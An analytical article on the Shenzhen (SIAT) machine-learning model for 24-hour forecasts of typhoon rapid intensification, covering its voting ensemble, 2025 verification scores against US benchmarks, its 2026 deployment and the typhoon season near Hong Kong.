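Feng quotes a statement in which Li said rapid intensification "rarely happens". In the data behind RIPA, the wind rose by at least 30 knots in 13% of about 5,400 overlapping 24-hour periods from 2000 to 2015. That is roughly 700 cases in 16 years, many of them from the same storms. In 2017 there were only 35 cases in all the oceans that the Joint Typhoon Warning Center covers.

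Only about 13% of cases in such data intensify rapidly, so always predicting "no" would be right 87% of the time, and even a good tree tends to predict "no". Suppose 100 past cases reach the same final group of a tree, and 40 of them intensified rapidly. That is about three times the usual rate, but an ordinary tree predicts "no" for the whole group because most of its cases did not intensify rapidly. RIPA instead gives forecasters a probability, and forecasts rapid intensification when that probability reaches 40%. Developers of yes-or-no classifiers can get a similar effect by counting each rare case several times in training, which catches more events but also produces more false alarms.

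Having few examples also makes it hard to tell a real pattern from a coincidence. If a tree keeps splitting the data until every group is pure, it may end with a rule that fits only one typhoon. Griffin and colleagues found that two networks trained on the same inputs could give significantly different probabilities for the same storm, partly because cases of rapid intensification were so few. They trained five networks and averaged the results. Small classifiers with few predictors suit such scarce data better than a large network, which is a good reason for SIAT's choice of method.

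### The vote

罗 (2026), in *国内首个,开始“上岗”!实现24小时台风快速增强预报*, and SIAT both state that the system forecasts rapid intensification when more than half of its classifiers predict it. With four classifiers, that means at least three. Only two predict rapid intensification for Storm K, so the system would not forecast it.

This rule makes the model cautious. Suppose that each classifier catches 50% of rapid intensification cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and that the classifiers make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least three of them catch a given case is

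4 × 0.5³ × 0.5 + 0.5⁴ = 0.31,

and the chance that at least three wrongly flag an ordinary case is

4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ = 0.0005.

Because the team required three votes, the ensemble catches 31% of cases, fewer than any one classifier, but wrongly flags only 0.05% of the others. If two votes were enough, it would catch 69% and wrongly flag 1.4%.

SIAT's four classifiers tend to make mistakes together because they are all built from decision trees and were trained on the same storms and the same best tracks. If the latest wind estimate for a typhoon is too low, all four will receive the wrong value for the recent wind change. A storm that strengthens while lopsided, as Meranti did, could mislead all four in the same way.

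The table shows how much this matters for 1,000 forecasts, including 70 cases of rapid intensification. In the middle row, the four classifiers give the same answer in half of the forecasts and make independent errors in the other half.

| Errors of the four classifiers | Cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Hits | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical (same as one classifier) | 50% | 5% | 35 | 47 | 57% |
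| Half shared | 41% | 2.5% | 28 | 23 | 45% |
| Independent | 31% | 0.05% | 22 | fewer than 1 | 2% |

Voting removes almost all false alarms if the classifiers' errors are independent, but nearly half of the warnings are still wrong if the classifiers share half of their errors. SIAT's classifiers probably share many of their errors, so the gain from voting is likely to be much closer to that in the middle row than in the last.

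Combining methods can make a forecast worse if one of them is poor. In a test of RIPA on 678 forecasts from 2016 and 2017, its logistic regression improved on the long-term average by 13% for a 30-knot rise in 24 hours, while its discriminant analysis was 4% worse than that average. Their combination improved on the average by 8%, less than the logistic regression alone. A vote has a similar weakness. If one of four classifiers almost never predicts rapid intensification, the other three must all predict it for the vote to pass, and in the example with independent errors the share of cases caught would fall from 31% to about 13%.

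## What the 2025 tests of the Shenzhen model showed

In the North Atlantic, the SIAT model gave few warnings and was right about most of them, as expected of a classifier that needs three votes out of four. In the western North Pacific, the ocean that matters to Hong Kong, it gave about twice as many warnings for every real case of rapid intensification as in the North Atlantic. It caught more cases there, but nearly half of its warnings were wrong.

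Zhang and colleagues published the results in the journal *Weather and Climate Extremes* in April 2025. They trained the model on storms from 2005 to 2020, validated it on storms from 2021 and 2022, and ran forecast tests on storms from 2016 to 2023. The tests used past storms, but with the real-time storm estimates and GFS forecasts that the model has to rely on in use. The abstract includes scores for the model's 24-hour forecasts but not for its 12-hour forecasts.

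### The scores as counts

The last four columns of the table follow from the two published scores. The counts are for every 100 real cases of rapid intensification.

| Test | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIAT model, North Atlantic, 2016–2020 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 27 | 73 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Best US deterministic model, North Atlantic, 2016–2020 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 21 | 79 | 21 | 0.17 |
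| SIAT model, North Atlantic, 2021–2023 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 24 | 76 | 12 | 0.21 |
| SIAT model, western North Pacific, 2021–2023 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 41 | 59 | 34 | 0.31 |

In the western North Pacific, 45% of the model's warnings were wrong. Since it correctly warned of 41 out of every 100 real cases, it must have given about 75 warnings per 100 cases, 34 of them false. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) recommends the critical success index for yes-or-no forecasts of rapid intensification because it counts both misses and false alarms.

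These counts treat the paper's "false alarm rate" as the false alarm ratio, which is the share of rapid-intensification forecasts that were wrong. If the term instead meant the share of ordinary cases wrongly flagged, the model would have flagged 45% of the ordinary cases in the western North Pacific but only 41% of the cases of rapid intensification, which is worse than random guessing. The gap would be wider in the later Atlantic test, at 33% against 24%. The American figure of 50% comes from DeMaria and colleagues, who define it as a ratio.

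Li, Jin and colleagues at Zhejiang University (2026), in *Causal-prior-constrained deep learning for rapid-intensification warning*, found rapid intensification in 7.39% of 3,004 records from 2020 to 2024, or about 44 cases a year. At its 2025 rates, the SIAT model would catch roughly 18 of these cases in an average year, miss 26 and raise 15 false alarms. Fewer typhoons would be involved, since one storm can supply several cases.

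Most of those typhoons never come near Hong Kong. The published score covers the whole western North Pacific. The abstract has no separate figure for the South China Sea, where storms have less time to strengthen before they reach land. SIAT's threshold is also higher than the Observatory's for that sea, so some forecasts that the test counts as correct would be misses under the Observatory's definition.

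### The American benchmark

A deterministic model forecasts a single wind speed, for example 95 knots tomorrow. If the storm's winds are 60 knots today, that forecast implies rapid intensification, and anyone can check afterwards whether it happened. A probabilistic tool instead gives the chance of rapid intensification, such as 30%. Zhang and colleagues compared their classifier with the best deterministic model in the Atlantic. The scores they quote, 21% and 50%, match those that DeMaria and colleagues published for HMON, an American regional physics-based model.

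HMON was a reasonable model to compare against because it had the highest detection rate of all the deterministic guidance in that evaluation and, according to the published figures, the highest critical success index. The thresholds also match closely. US best tracks record wind in steps of 5 knots, so a rise of more than 15 m/s and a rise of at least 30 knots cover the same cases.

But the deterministic models do not include the SHIPS rapid intensification index or DTOPS, the American tools most like the SIAT model. DeMaria and colleagues scored these two only as probabilities, so their study gives no detection rate for them to compare with SIAT's 27%. To make that comparison, someone would have to choose a probability above which a forecast counts as a warning, then run the American tools and the SIAT model on the same storms.

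The conditions were not quite equal for HMON either. It entered service in 2017, so its score leaves out the first of the five seasons. The storm records for 2020 were still preliminary when DeMaria and colleagues used them. Regional models usually finish their runs after the National Hurricane Center's deadline for issuing a forecast, so the evaluation used adjusted output from the previous run where possible, because that was what forecasters had available. Zhang and colleagues do not state in the abstract whether their model had to meet the same deadline. If it used GFS forecasts that arrived later, it had more recent information than HMON.

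The Atlantic had about 124 cases in those five years, so a gain of six percentage points in detection amounts to about seven more cases caught. With 124 independent cases, a detection rate of 27% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the improvement could be luck. The fall in false alarms is harder to attribute to chance. On the same assumptions, the SIAT model gave about 41 warnings and HMON about 52, which puts the underlying false alarm ratio somewhere between 6% and 30% for the SIAT model and between 36% and 64% for HMON. Overlapping cases from the same storm make all of these ranges too narrow, but the gap between the models is wide. The Atlantic test therefore gives stronger evidence that the SIAT model's warnings were more often right than that it caught more storms.

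### From one model to "the US National Hurricane Centre"

Zhang and colleagues' abstract compares the model with a single piece of the guidance used by forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center. The announcement and press coverage described the comparison more broadly. In June 2026 China News Service, reporting SIAT's announcement, said the model had been compared with the center's best forecast system. SIAT called it "the operational forecast system" of the center in its English release, and Feng wrote of "forecasts from the US National Hurricane Centre". A reader would naturally take Feng's phrase to mean the official forecasts, which people issue after looking at all the guidance.

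The official forecasts would have been easier to beat. In 2016–2020 they caught 14% of Atlantic cases with a false alarm ratio of 32%, which is 14 caught and 7 false alarms per 100 real cases. The SIAT model caught nearly twice as many with about the same number of false alarms. The newspaper version describes the wrong comparison, but the published numbers would support its claim.

They would support it only in a limited sense, though, because official forecasters have to forecast a wind speed. When rapid intensification is possible but unlikely, a sensible wind speed forecast counts as a "no". Zhang and colleagues built their model only to answer whether a storm will rapidly intensify, which gives it an advantage in a yes-or-no test.

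Du reports that the team tested the model against all Atlantic cases of rapid intensification from those years. The team must also have included cases without rapid intensification, because false alarms can only occur in those cases. The false alarm ratio depends on how many there were. If they made up a smaller share of the SIAT test than of the American evaluation, the SIAT test's ratio would look better for that reason alone.

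The benchmark is also getting old, so a model that beat HMON's scores from 2016–2020 might not beat the guidance available in 2026. Moskaitis and colleagues reported in 2024 that regional models had improved markedly at forecasting rapid intensification over the past decade. Official forecasts have also improved relative to the models. In a preview of its 2025 verification report, the National Hurricane Center found that its forecasts had a higher detection rate and critical success index for rapidly strengthening storms than any of the real-time models it compared them with.

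The abstract gives no benchmark for the western North Pacific. The Atlantic result can't serve as one, because the same guidance can perform very differently in different oceans, as HCCA did in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. The nearest substitute comes from Li and colleagues, who rebuilt the discriminant formula of the SHIPS index for western North Pacific storms of 2020 to 2024. Its two versions had critical success indices of 0.20 and 0.22, against 0.31 for the SIAT model in 2021–2023. This comparison is loose because the storms differed, but it favours the SIAT model. The rebuilt formula scored lower even though it had the advantage of best tracks and reanalysis data, while the SIAT model had to use real-time estimates and forecasts.

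### Storms the model had already learned from

The team trained the model on a period that includes every year of the Atlantic comparison, 2016 to 2020. Zhang and colleagues call their forecast tests independent, but do not explain in the abstract how they could be, given this overlap. They may have trained a separate model for each test year using only the other years, a common method that would remove the overlap. Or they may have meant only that the test data came from different sources than the training data.

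Decision trees can memorise their training cases, including coincidences, and then do worse on new storms, so a score from the training years can overstate the model's forecasting skill.

Real-time inputs weaken this effect but don't remove it. A storm with wind shear of 6 m/s in the reanalysis might have had 7 m/s in the GFS forecast, which could send it down a different branch of the tree. But many inputs would be close to their training values, so the storm would often still end up in the same group as in training.

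The model probably did not rely mainly on remembering cases from its training years, since it would then have detected far more than 27% of them. However, in the Atlantic tests of 2021–2023, which came after the training years, detection fell from 27% to 24% and the false alarm ratio rose from 18% to 33%, so the number of false alarms per 100 real cases doubled. Either memory or chance could explain the decline. If those three seasons had about 25 cases each, as in the previous five years, the model gave only about 27 warnings, and a ratio of 33% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

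Even the later years were not entirely new to the developers, because 2021 and 2022 were the validation years, which developers use to compare versions of a model and choose its settings. The final model never trains on these years, but it is chosen for doing well on them, so its score there tends to be somewhat too high. For example, the skill score of Li and colleagues' own model fell from 0.332 on the two years they used to choose its parts to 0.259 on the next five years, although different storms may account for some of the drop.

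According to the dates in the abstract, 2023 is the only year the team used for neither training nor validation, but the abstract combines the 2023 results with those from 2021 and 2022. A separate score for 2023 would be useful but imprecise. With about 44 cases in the western North Pacific, the detection rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Scores also vary a lot from year to year. Li and colleagues' skill score for the same model ranged from 0.159 in 2022 to 0.298 in 2021.

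Li and colleagues used a stricter design. They trained their system on data from 2000 to 2017, chose its settings using 2018 and 2019, and then scored the fixed system once on 2020 to 2024. When they compared it with an older scheme developed with data up to 2021, they pointed out that the older scheme's scores included years used to develop it. By that standard, SIAT's Atlantic result needs the same warning unless the team fitted separate models.

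In another respect the SIAT test was the harder one. Li and colleagues tested their system on best tracks and reanalysis data, which forecasters don't have during a storm. Zhang and colleagues gave their model the flawed estimates and forecasts it would have to work with in use. Much of the promise of earlier machine-learning methods rested on cleaner data. The model also improved on HMON in both detection and false alarms, which it could not have done just by warning more or less often. If its true skill were only as good as its weaker Atlantic scores from 2021–2023, it would still beat HMON's scores from 2016–2020, with 24 cases caught instead of 21 and 12 false alarms instead of 21.

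All of these scores come from people who worked on the model. Lyu Xinyan, a senior engineer at the National Meteorological Centre, and Wong Wai-kin of the Hong Kong Observatory co-wrote the paper, and both have since spoken publicly about the model. Their involvement may explain why the team tested it on real-time data. It also means that neither weather service was an independent judge of the results.

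### What a warning is worth to a forecaster

Li and colleagues found that the overall frequency of rapid intensification in the western North Pacific is about 7%. The chance that a storm will intensify rapidly rises to 55% when the SIAT model predicts it. A "no" from the model lowers the chance only to about 5%, because the model misses 59 of every 100 real cases. A forecaster on duty therefore has good reason to look at the storm again after a "yes", but learns very little from a "no", because rapid intensification was already unlikely.

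Under DeMaria and colleagues' standard, at least half of a useful model's warnings must be right. HMON only just met this standard in the Atlantic. The SIAT model met it in all three tests, but only narrowly in the western North Pacific, where its false alarm ratio was 45%. With about 130 cases in three years, the true ratio could be anywhere from 35% to 55%.

Whether to act on a warning depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let M be the cost of a missed case and F the cost of a false alarm. A forecaster who never predicted rapid intensification would pay 100M for every 100 real cases. One who followed the SIAT model in the western North Pacific would pay

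59M + 34F,

which is less as long as a false alarm costs no more than about 1.2 times as much as a miss. In the Atlantic comparison the costs make no difference, since 73M + 6F is less than HMON's 79M + 21F whatever M and F are.

In Hong Kong, missing a rapid intensification is probably worse than a false warning, because people may have prepared for a much weaker storm. A false warning from the model does not shut down the city by itself, since even a stronger storm may pass too far away to matter. It does harm if it pushes the wind forecast too high and leads the Observatory to issue an unnecessary No. 8 signal, because a day's shutdown costs billions of Hong Kong dollars.

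If misses are much worse than false alarms, requiring three votes out of four may be too strict. Suppose that accepting two votes raised the number of cases caught in the western North Pacific from 41 to 55 and the number of false alarms from 34 to 83. The change would add 14 catches and 49 false alarms, so it would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. These numbers are invented, but the weather services could find the real ones by recording how each of the four classifiers voted. A forecaster who could see the votes would not need a fixed rule, and could take two votes more seriously for a storm heading towards Hong Kong than for one far out over the Pacific.

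Repeated false alarms can also make forecasters trust a model less. American forecasters became more reluctant to predict rapid intensification in the 1990s, when their guidance on it was poor. The SIAT model is far more reliable than that guidance, but at its western North Pacific rates it would give a forecaster about 33 warnings a year, and 15 of them would be wrong. A single typhoon could produce several of those false alarms in a row.

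## The 2026 installation and the typhoon season that followed

The SIAT model's 2025 scores all came from past storms. It began running on live storms in late May 2026. Li told Feng, whose report appeared on 19 June, that the system had been installed about three weeks earlier and had given real-time updates on Typhoon Jangmi.

Jangmi became a tropical depression on 26 May and came ashore in Japan on 3 June, so the model probably followed it for about the last five of its eight days. By the Japan Meteorological Agency's estimates, Jangmi's ten-minute winds were at least 65 km/h when it was named and never passed 110 km/h. They could therefore have risen by at most 45 km/h, which is below SIAT's threshold of more than 54 km/h in a day. On those figures, Jangmi was an easy test, because a model that always answered "no" to the 24-hour question would have been right every time. Feng does not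 report what the updates contained.

### Four accounts of the installation

罗, writing in China's Science and Technology Daily, learned of the installation from SIAT on 12 June. Xinhua, the state news agency, published an English report on 15 June, and SIAT published the same report the next day.

| Date | Source | Where the model runs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 罗 | National Meteorological Centre and Hong Kong Observatory | Deployment and practical testing complete at both |
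| 15 June | Xinhua | National Meteorological Centre | Deployment and real-world testing recently completed |
| 16 June | SIAT, in English | National Meteorological Centre | As Xinhua |
| 19 June | Feng | National Meteorological Centre and Hong Kong Observatory | Recently deployed; evaluation continuing |

The English text does not mention Hong Kong, but the Observatory probably does have the model. Wong Wai-kin, the Observatory's senior scientific officer for forecast development, told Feng that the team would continue to use real-time data to evaluate the model's performance. 罗's wording suggests that the model was installed at the National Meteorological Centre first and at the Observatory later, so Li's "three weeks" may apply to only one of the installations.

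The accounts differ more on how far the testing had progressed. If the model was installed at the end of May, SIAT declared real-world testing complete after about two weeks and one storm. That is long enough to check whether the data arrive on time and the program runs without crashing, but much too short to measure how often the warnings are right. Wong's remark shows that testing of the warnings' accuracy was still going on.

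The two officials who have commented, both co-authors of the 2025 paper, spoke modestly. Lyu Xinyan of the National Meteorological Centre called 24-hour forecasts of rapid intensification an important reference for China's intensity forecasting. Forecasters consult a reference along with other guidance. Feng's opening line, that the model "can solve" one of the toughest problems in forecasting, goes well beyond what either official claimed.

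### The claim to be first

罗 describes the model as the first in China to reach practical use for forecasting rapid intensification 24 hours ahead. The 24-hour lead time matters because the National Meteorological Centre already had a tool for 12 hours. According to the Typhoon Committee, that tool uses a sequence of satellite cloud images to predict whether a typhoon will rapidly intensify within the next 12 hours, with an accuracy above 75%.

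A score of 75% is hard to interpret for a rare event. If 70 of 1,000 forecasts preceded rapid intensification, and the classifier were right 75% of the time both for those cases and for the other 930, it would catch about 53 cases and raise about 233 false alarms. About four in five of its warnings would be wrong. The centre may have tested the classifier on roughly equal numbers of both kinds of case, where 75% would be a respectable score, but the Typhoon Committee does not report the proportions.

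A 24-hour model that the National Meteorological Centre's own staff had already published is a stronger challenge to the claim. 渠, 董 and colleagues (2024), in *基于XGBoost的西北太平洋台风快速增强预报模型*, used XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting closely related to the LightGBM in SIAT's ensemble. They trained it on western North Pacific storms from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on storms from 2021 and 2022. The most important predictor was typhoon "fullness", which compares the radius of the strongest winds with the radius of the gales. A storm is full if its strongest winds lie close to the centre of a broad area of gales. The next four predictors were the temperature about 12 kilometres up, the wind change over the previous six hours, the potential intensity, and the spreading of air at the storm's top. Like Li's team, they found that a measure of the storm's own structure was useful alongside the usual predictors.

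They built two versions and trained the first on GFS analyses, which describe the weather as it was. It performed worse when run on GFS forecasts. They trained the second on the forecasts, so it could adjust for their errors. If the GFS tends to forecast wind shear that is too weak, for example, the second version's trees can use lower shear thresholds. This recovered more than half of the lost performance. Li's team trained its model on a reanalysis and then ran it on forecasts, so training on forecasts might improve that model too.

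The published scores are a miss rate, a false positive rate and a threat score, also called the critical success index. The false positive rate must be the share of ordinary cases that the model wrongly flagged. If it were the share of warnings that were wrong, a model with 72 hits and a rate of 25% would have had only 24 false alarms and a critical success index of 0.58, but the published index is 0.30. Working backwards from 0.30 gives the counts below, again for every 100 real cases.

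| Model and input | Caught | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, first version, analyses | 75 | 134 | 64% | 0.32 |
| XGBoost, first version, real-time forecasts | 68 | 152 | 69% | 0.27 |
| XGBoost, second version, real-time forecasts | 72 | 140 | 66% | 0.30 |
| SIAT model, real-time forecasts, 2021–2023 | 41 | 34 | 45% | 0.31 |

The two models are level on the combined score. The centre's own model predicts nearly three-quarters of the cases, but two out of three of its warnings are wrong. SIAT's model predicts two-fifths of the cases, and a little under half of its warnings are wrong.

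The tie probably makes the XGBoost model look better than it is. Its scores imply that about 15% of its test cases were rapid intensification, roughly double the 7% that Li, Jin and colleagues at Zhejiang University found for the same ocean. Qu and colleagues may have used a lower threshold or left out some storms. If the share were 7% and the model's two rates stayed the same, the model would raise about 330 false alarms per 100 real cases and its index would fall to 0.17. But nobody has published the share for SIAT's test either, so ranking the two models would require running both on the same storms.

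渠 and colleagues offer their XGBoost model as a reference for real-time forecasting, but do not report that the centre adopted it. SIAT's claim holds if the centre never used that model routinely. The claim can only apply to China in any case, because the American forecasting aid RIPA has covered the same ocean for years.

The centre's forecasters also have AI tools for the steps before and after forecasting rapid intensification. One finds the storm in satellite images, succeeding nearly 95% of the time with severe tropical storms and anything stronger, but only 40 to 90% of the time with weaker systems. Two more estimate the current wind from the images. One of these, Nanjing University's DeepTCNet network, takes fullness as an input. Another tool corrects the winds in global AI forecasts, which cuts their average error by 40%.

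The estimate of current wind matters a good deal to any rapid intensification model. In a test on 2020 storms, the centre's own estimator had a typical (root mean square) error of 5.4 m/s. The recent wind change is the difference between two such estimates. If their errors were independent, its typical error would be

√(5.4² + 5.4²) = 7.6 m/s.

In the Atlantic data behind the American index, storms about to intensify rapidly had strengthened by only 2.8 m/s more in the previous 12 hours than other storms. Estimation error is a smaller problem than this figure suggests, because errors in successive estimates of the same storm tend to go in the same direction and forecasters also use other evidence. Still, one of the model's leading predictors, the change in wind speed over the previous 12 hours, is noisy.

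### From an alert to a warning signal

Suppose a typhoon has winds of 110 km/h and is a day away from Hong Kong. Without rapid intensification it will reach 125 km/h, and with it 175 km/h. At the SIAT model's rates in the western North Pacific, the chance of the stronger outcome is about 55% after a "yes" and 5% after a "no". The average forecast is then

0.55 × 175 + 0.45 × 125 = 153 km/h after a "yes", and
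0.05 × 175 + 0.95 × 125 = 128 km/h after a "no".

An alert therefore justifies raising the wind forecast by about 25 km/h. The forecaster still has to choose what to publish, and 153 km/h is awkward because neither outcome is close to it. If the Observatory's hybrid model also shows a tight, strengthening core, 175 km/h is the better forecast. If the latest satellite images show shear tearing the cloud away from the centre, the forecaster may disregard the alert.

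A storm's peak wind also differs from the wind in the city. In a *Tropical Cyclone Warning Bulletin* on a depression in September 2025, the Hong Kong Observatory tied higher signals to the storm's intensity, the distance of its strong winds from Hong Kong and changes in the local wind. Two weeks later, for Ragasa, whose strength was not in doubt, the Observatory mentioned only distance and local winds.

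A common rough rule puts the wind at distance r from the centre at

V(r) = V × √(R ÷ r),

where V is the maximum sustained wind and R is the radius at which it blows. The table applies this to the invented typhoon with R at 30 kilometres. The signals are those that match the winds at sea level, leaving out the shelter of hills and buildings.

| Closest distance | Wind, no rapid intensification | Wind, rapid intensification | Signal |
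|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km | 108 km/h | 152 km/h | No. 8 or No. 10 |
| 80 km | 77 km/h | 107 km/h | No. 8 either way |
| 200 km | 48 km/h | 68 km/h | No. 3 or No. 8 |
| 330 km | 38 km/h | 53 km/h | No. 1 or No. 3 |

Whether the alert changes the signal depends on where the storm goes. Even the best models' one-day track forecasts are normally off by about 50 kilometres, enough to move the storm from one row to the next. The ring of strongest wind also tends to shrink during rapid intensification, as it did in Yagi. If R fell to 20 kilometres in the third row, the wind in the city would be 55 km/h instead of 68, and the No. 3 signal would be enough. A yes-or-no classifier does not help the forecaster predict the storm's track or size.

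The alert is probably most useful for decisions that have to be made early. The Observatory can raise a signal within hours as anemometers record stronger winds, but an airline needs to move aircraft, crews and passengers before the wind arrives. Airlines are also affected by storms far from Hong Kong. Jangmi never threatened the city, but Cathay Pacific and Hong Kong Airlines had to cancel or reschedule flights to Japan because of it. A hospital or construction site that would prepare differently for a No. 10 signal than for a No. 8 also benefits from a day's notice that the higher signal has become likely.

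People make each of these decisions, and no model's output triggers a warning signal by itself. The education authorities decide about schools, and airlines decide about their own flights. An alert from the SIAT model reaches them only if a forecaster trusts it enough to change the forecast.

### The season near Hong Kong

In March, the Observatory's director, Chan Pak-wai, presented a forecast of four to seven tropical cyclones for the year, according to China Daily (2026). That is near normal and far below the 14 in 2025, the most since 1946. The count includes storms of any strength that come within 500 kilometres of the city, although many news reports call them all typhoons. Feng reports that the Observatory also warned that some could become super typhoons because of El Niño, the periodic warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific. In El Niño years, typhoons tend to form farther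 east and so spend longer over warm water before they reach land. Cheung (2026), in *Hong Kong set for stronger storms and wetter winter this year*, reported that the environmental group Friends of the Earth was giving a similar warning by late July.

Four storms affected the waters near Hong Kong between July and early September. The July entries come from the Hong Kong Observatory's *The Weather of July 2026* (2026), and the August entries come mainly from the Hong Kong Government's *August features record-breaking high temperatures* (2026).

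| Storm | Path | Strengthening | Highest signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maysak, 1–5 July | Central South China Sea, past Hainan, into Guangxi | Depression to severe tropical storm in three days | No. 1 |
| Noul, 23–26 July | Luzon Strait to Huizhou, 80 km from the Observatory | Depression to severe typhoon in three days | No. 9 |
| Narra, 20–26 August | Lingered near Beibu Wan, ashore near Wuchuan | Formed slowly from a broad trough | None mentioned |
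| Saudel, from 31 August | Remnant from Zhejiang, re-formed off Hainan | Regained depression strength | No. 1 as of 1 September |

Maysak brought the year's first signal on 2 July, so the season began about when the Observatory had expected. Saudel came ashore in Zhejiang on 28 August, crossed eastern and central China, died out, and revived over the sea south-east of Hainan three days later. On 1 September it was a little over 200 kilometres south-east of Hong Kong, and the Observatory thought a No. 3 signal unlikely, according to RTHK's *T1 to be in force at least through Wednesday morning* (2026). The 香港商報 (Hong Kong Commercial Daily) reported just after midnight on 4 September that the Observatory had cancelled all cyclone signals.

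Noul and Saudel both came well within 500 kilometres of Hong Kong. So did Narra, since Wuchuan is about 360 kilometres away. On 24 August, however, the Observatory saw little chance of a signal unless the storm moved nearer the Pearl River estuary (RTHK's *Chance of T1 alert not high as storms keep distance* (2026)). Maysak was borderline. That makes three or four storms by early September, on course for the lower part of the forecast range.

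The wider ocean was busier. By early December the Japan Meteorological Agency had counted 32 named storms, against an average of about 25, though its count of 15 typhoons was close to normal. At least three of them, Sinlaku in April, Bavi in July and Champi in October, reached ten-minute winds of 215 km/h, well into Hong Kong's super typhoon class. The Observatory counted 13 tropical cyclones in August alone. Four of that month's storms formed within six days and existed at the same time, according to HKUST's *The Month-Long Warning* (2026). An automatic classifier is useful in weeks like that because it can check every storm at every update, and a forecaster with four storms to follow can look first at the one it flags.

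Much of this activity affected the mainland more than Hong Kong. Bavi, Dolphin and Saudel all struck Zhejiang as typhoons. In Hong Kong, air sinking around the edge of Dolphin helped push the temperature at the Observatory to 36.9°C on 9 August, the highest on record.

### Noul

Noul was the only one of the four storms near Hong Kong that might have intensified rapidly. It formed east of the Philippines early on 23 July and crossed the Luzon Strait over the next two days. By about 5 a.m. on 25 July it was a typhoon in the north-eastern South China Sea. The Observatory expected it to make landfall the next day between Huizhou and Jieyang, but was unsure how close to Hong Kong it would pass and how far its gales would extend, according to RTHK's *T3 expected Sat afternoon, higher signals possible* (2026).

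It took the western end of that range, the end nearest Hong Kong, and was still strengthening as it arrived.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July, 8.40 p.m. | No. 1 signal |
| 25 July, 1.20 p.m. | No. 3 |
| 25 July, 10.10 p.m. | No. 8 |
| 26 July, 1.00 a.m. | Noul is a severe typhoon |
| 26 July, 1.10 a.m. | No. 9 |
| 26 July, 7.10 a.m. | Back to No. 8 |
| 26 July, 12.40 p.m. | Back to No. 3 |
| 26 July, 7.10 p.m. | All signals cancelled |

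The city was under a No. 8 signal or higher for 14 and a half hours. Gales blew over many places, including Victoria Harbour, with storm force winds at times offshore and on high ground. At least 21 people were injured, and there were at least 331 reports of fallen trees. Cheung (2026) reported in *Typhoon Noul* that operators cancelled more than 700 flights and more than 190 high-speed trains on the Sunday.

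Whether Noul's strengthening counts as rapid is unclear, because the Observatory's July review gives its class at each stage but no wind speeds. Noul grew from a tropical depression, with winds of at most 62 km/h, to a severe typhoon, with winds of at least 150 km/h, in about three days. It therefore gained at least 88 km/h, an average of roughly 30 km/h a day, which is below every threshold in use. But the strengthening may have been uneven. A rise from 95 km/h at 1 a.m. on 25 July to 150 km/h a day later would pass both the Observatory's 40 km/h threshold for the South China Sea and SIAT's, while a rise from 115 km/h over the same day would pass neither.

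News reports don't help establish how strong Noul was. On the night of 25 July, Xinhua's *Hong Kong issues No. 8 typhoon signal as Noul draws near* (2026) called it a super typhoon. According to the Observatory, Noul was two classes lower at that hour and never became a super typhoon. The mainland averages wind speeds over a shorter time, but this raises them by only a few per cent, too little to explain the difference.

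For Noul, a 24-hour warning in time for the No. 8 signal had to reach forecasters by about 10 p.m. on 24 July, when the No. 1 had been in force for an hour and a half. A forecast of rapid intensification at that point would have given them a reason to plan for a stronger storm while its track was still uncertain. A 12-hour warning could have come as late as the next morning, after the storm had become a typhoon, and would have covered its last strengthening before landfall. The Observatory does not mention the SIAT model in its July review, and the signals alone are not enough to establish what guidance its forecasters had.

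### What the global AI models showed in advance

The SIAT model works only on storms that already exist, so it could not help predict whether a storm would form and head for Hong Kong, which was the first question each time. Forecasters and the public had the global AI models for that.

In the second half of May, three of those models predicted completely different tracks for a storm expected within about a week. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that FuXi predicted the storm would form east of the Philippines on 30 May, enter the South China Sea and pass within 400 kilometres of Hong Kong. FengWu predicted it would form near Guam and move to the waters east of Japan, and Pangu-Weather predicted it would pass eastern Taiwan on the way to Kagoshima in southern Japan. The storm was almost certainly Jangmi, which came ashore in Wakayama, Japan, about 500 kilometres from Kagoshima.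 Pangu-Weather's forecast was the closest of the three.

Sun Zhi, the chief technology officer of the company that sells FengWu's forecasts to industry, said that the model predicted Dolphin's landfall in August five days ahead, to within 30 minutes and 30 kilometres (AsiaOne's *China bets on AI weather forecasting as extreme weather intensifies* (2026)). This was an exceptionally good forecast, since the Observatory's average five-day track error for AI models in 2024 was 300 to 400 kilometres. But Sun chose the example afterwards and has a commercial interest in the model. He also said that AI models are still worse than conventional ones at forecasting intensity.

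HKUST says that a run of its own long-range model, started on 13 July, two weeks before Dolphin formed, marked out the area where the typhoon would form and a likely path towards eastern China. The forecast was a map of probabilities. Three typhoons struck Zhejiang that season, so a map that favoured eastern China had a good chance of matching one of them. Judging the model also requires knowing how it did in weeks when no typhoon came.

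On 6 September, FengWu's forecast on the Observatory's Earth Weather site showed a tropical cyclone passing within 400 kilometres of Hong Kong the following Saturday. The Observatory itself was forecasting only a broad area of low pressure over the central South China Sea and had issued no cyclone warning, according to The News International's *AI model flags possible cyclone near Hong Kong* (2026). Four days later, the Observatory still expected a low, which would combine with the north-east monsoon to strengthen winds at the weekend. It was considering a Strong Monsoon Signal, a separate warning for winds not directly caused by a cyclone. 星島頭條's *天文台料周末風勢增強 是否有熱帶氣旋存變數 東北季風共同影響 或重演19年前「利奇馬」爭議？* (2026) reported that it was still uncertain whether a cyclone would form. FengWu had correctly predicted the disturbance nearly a week ahead, but it was unclear how strong the disturbance would get.

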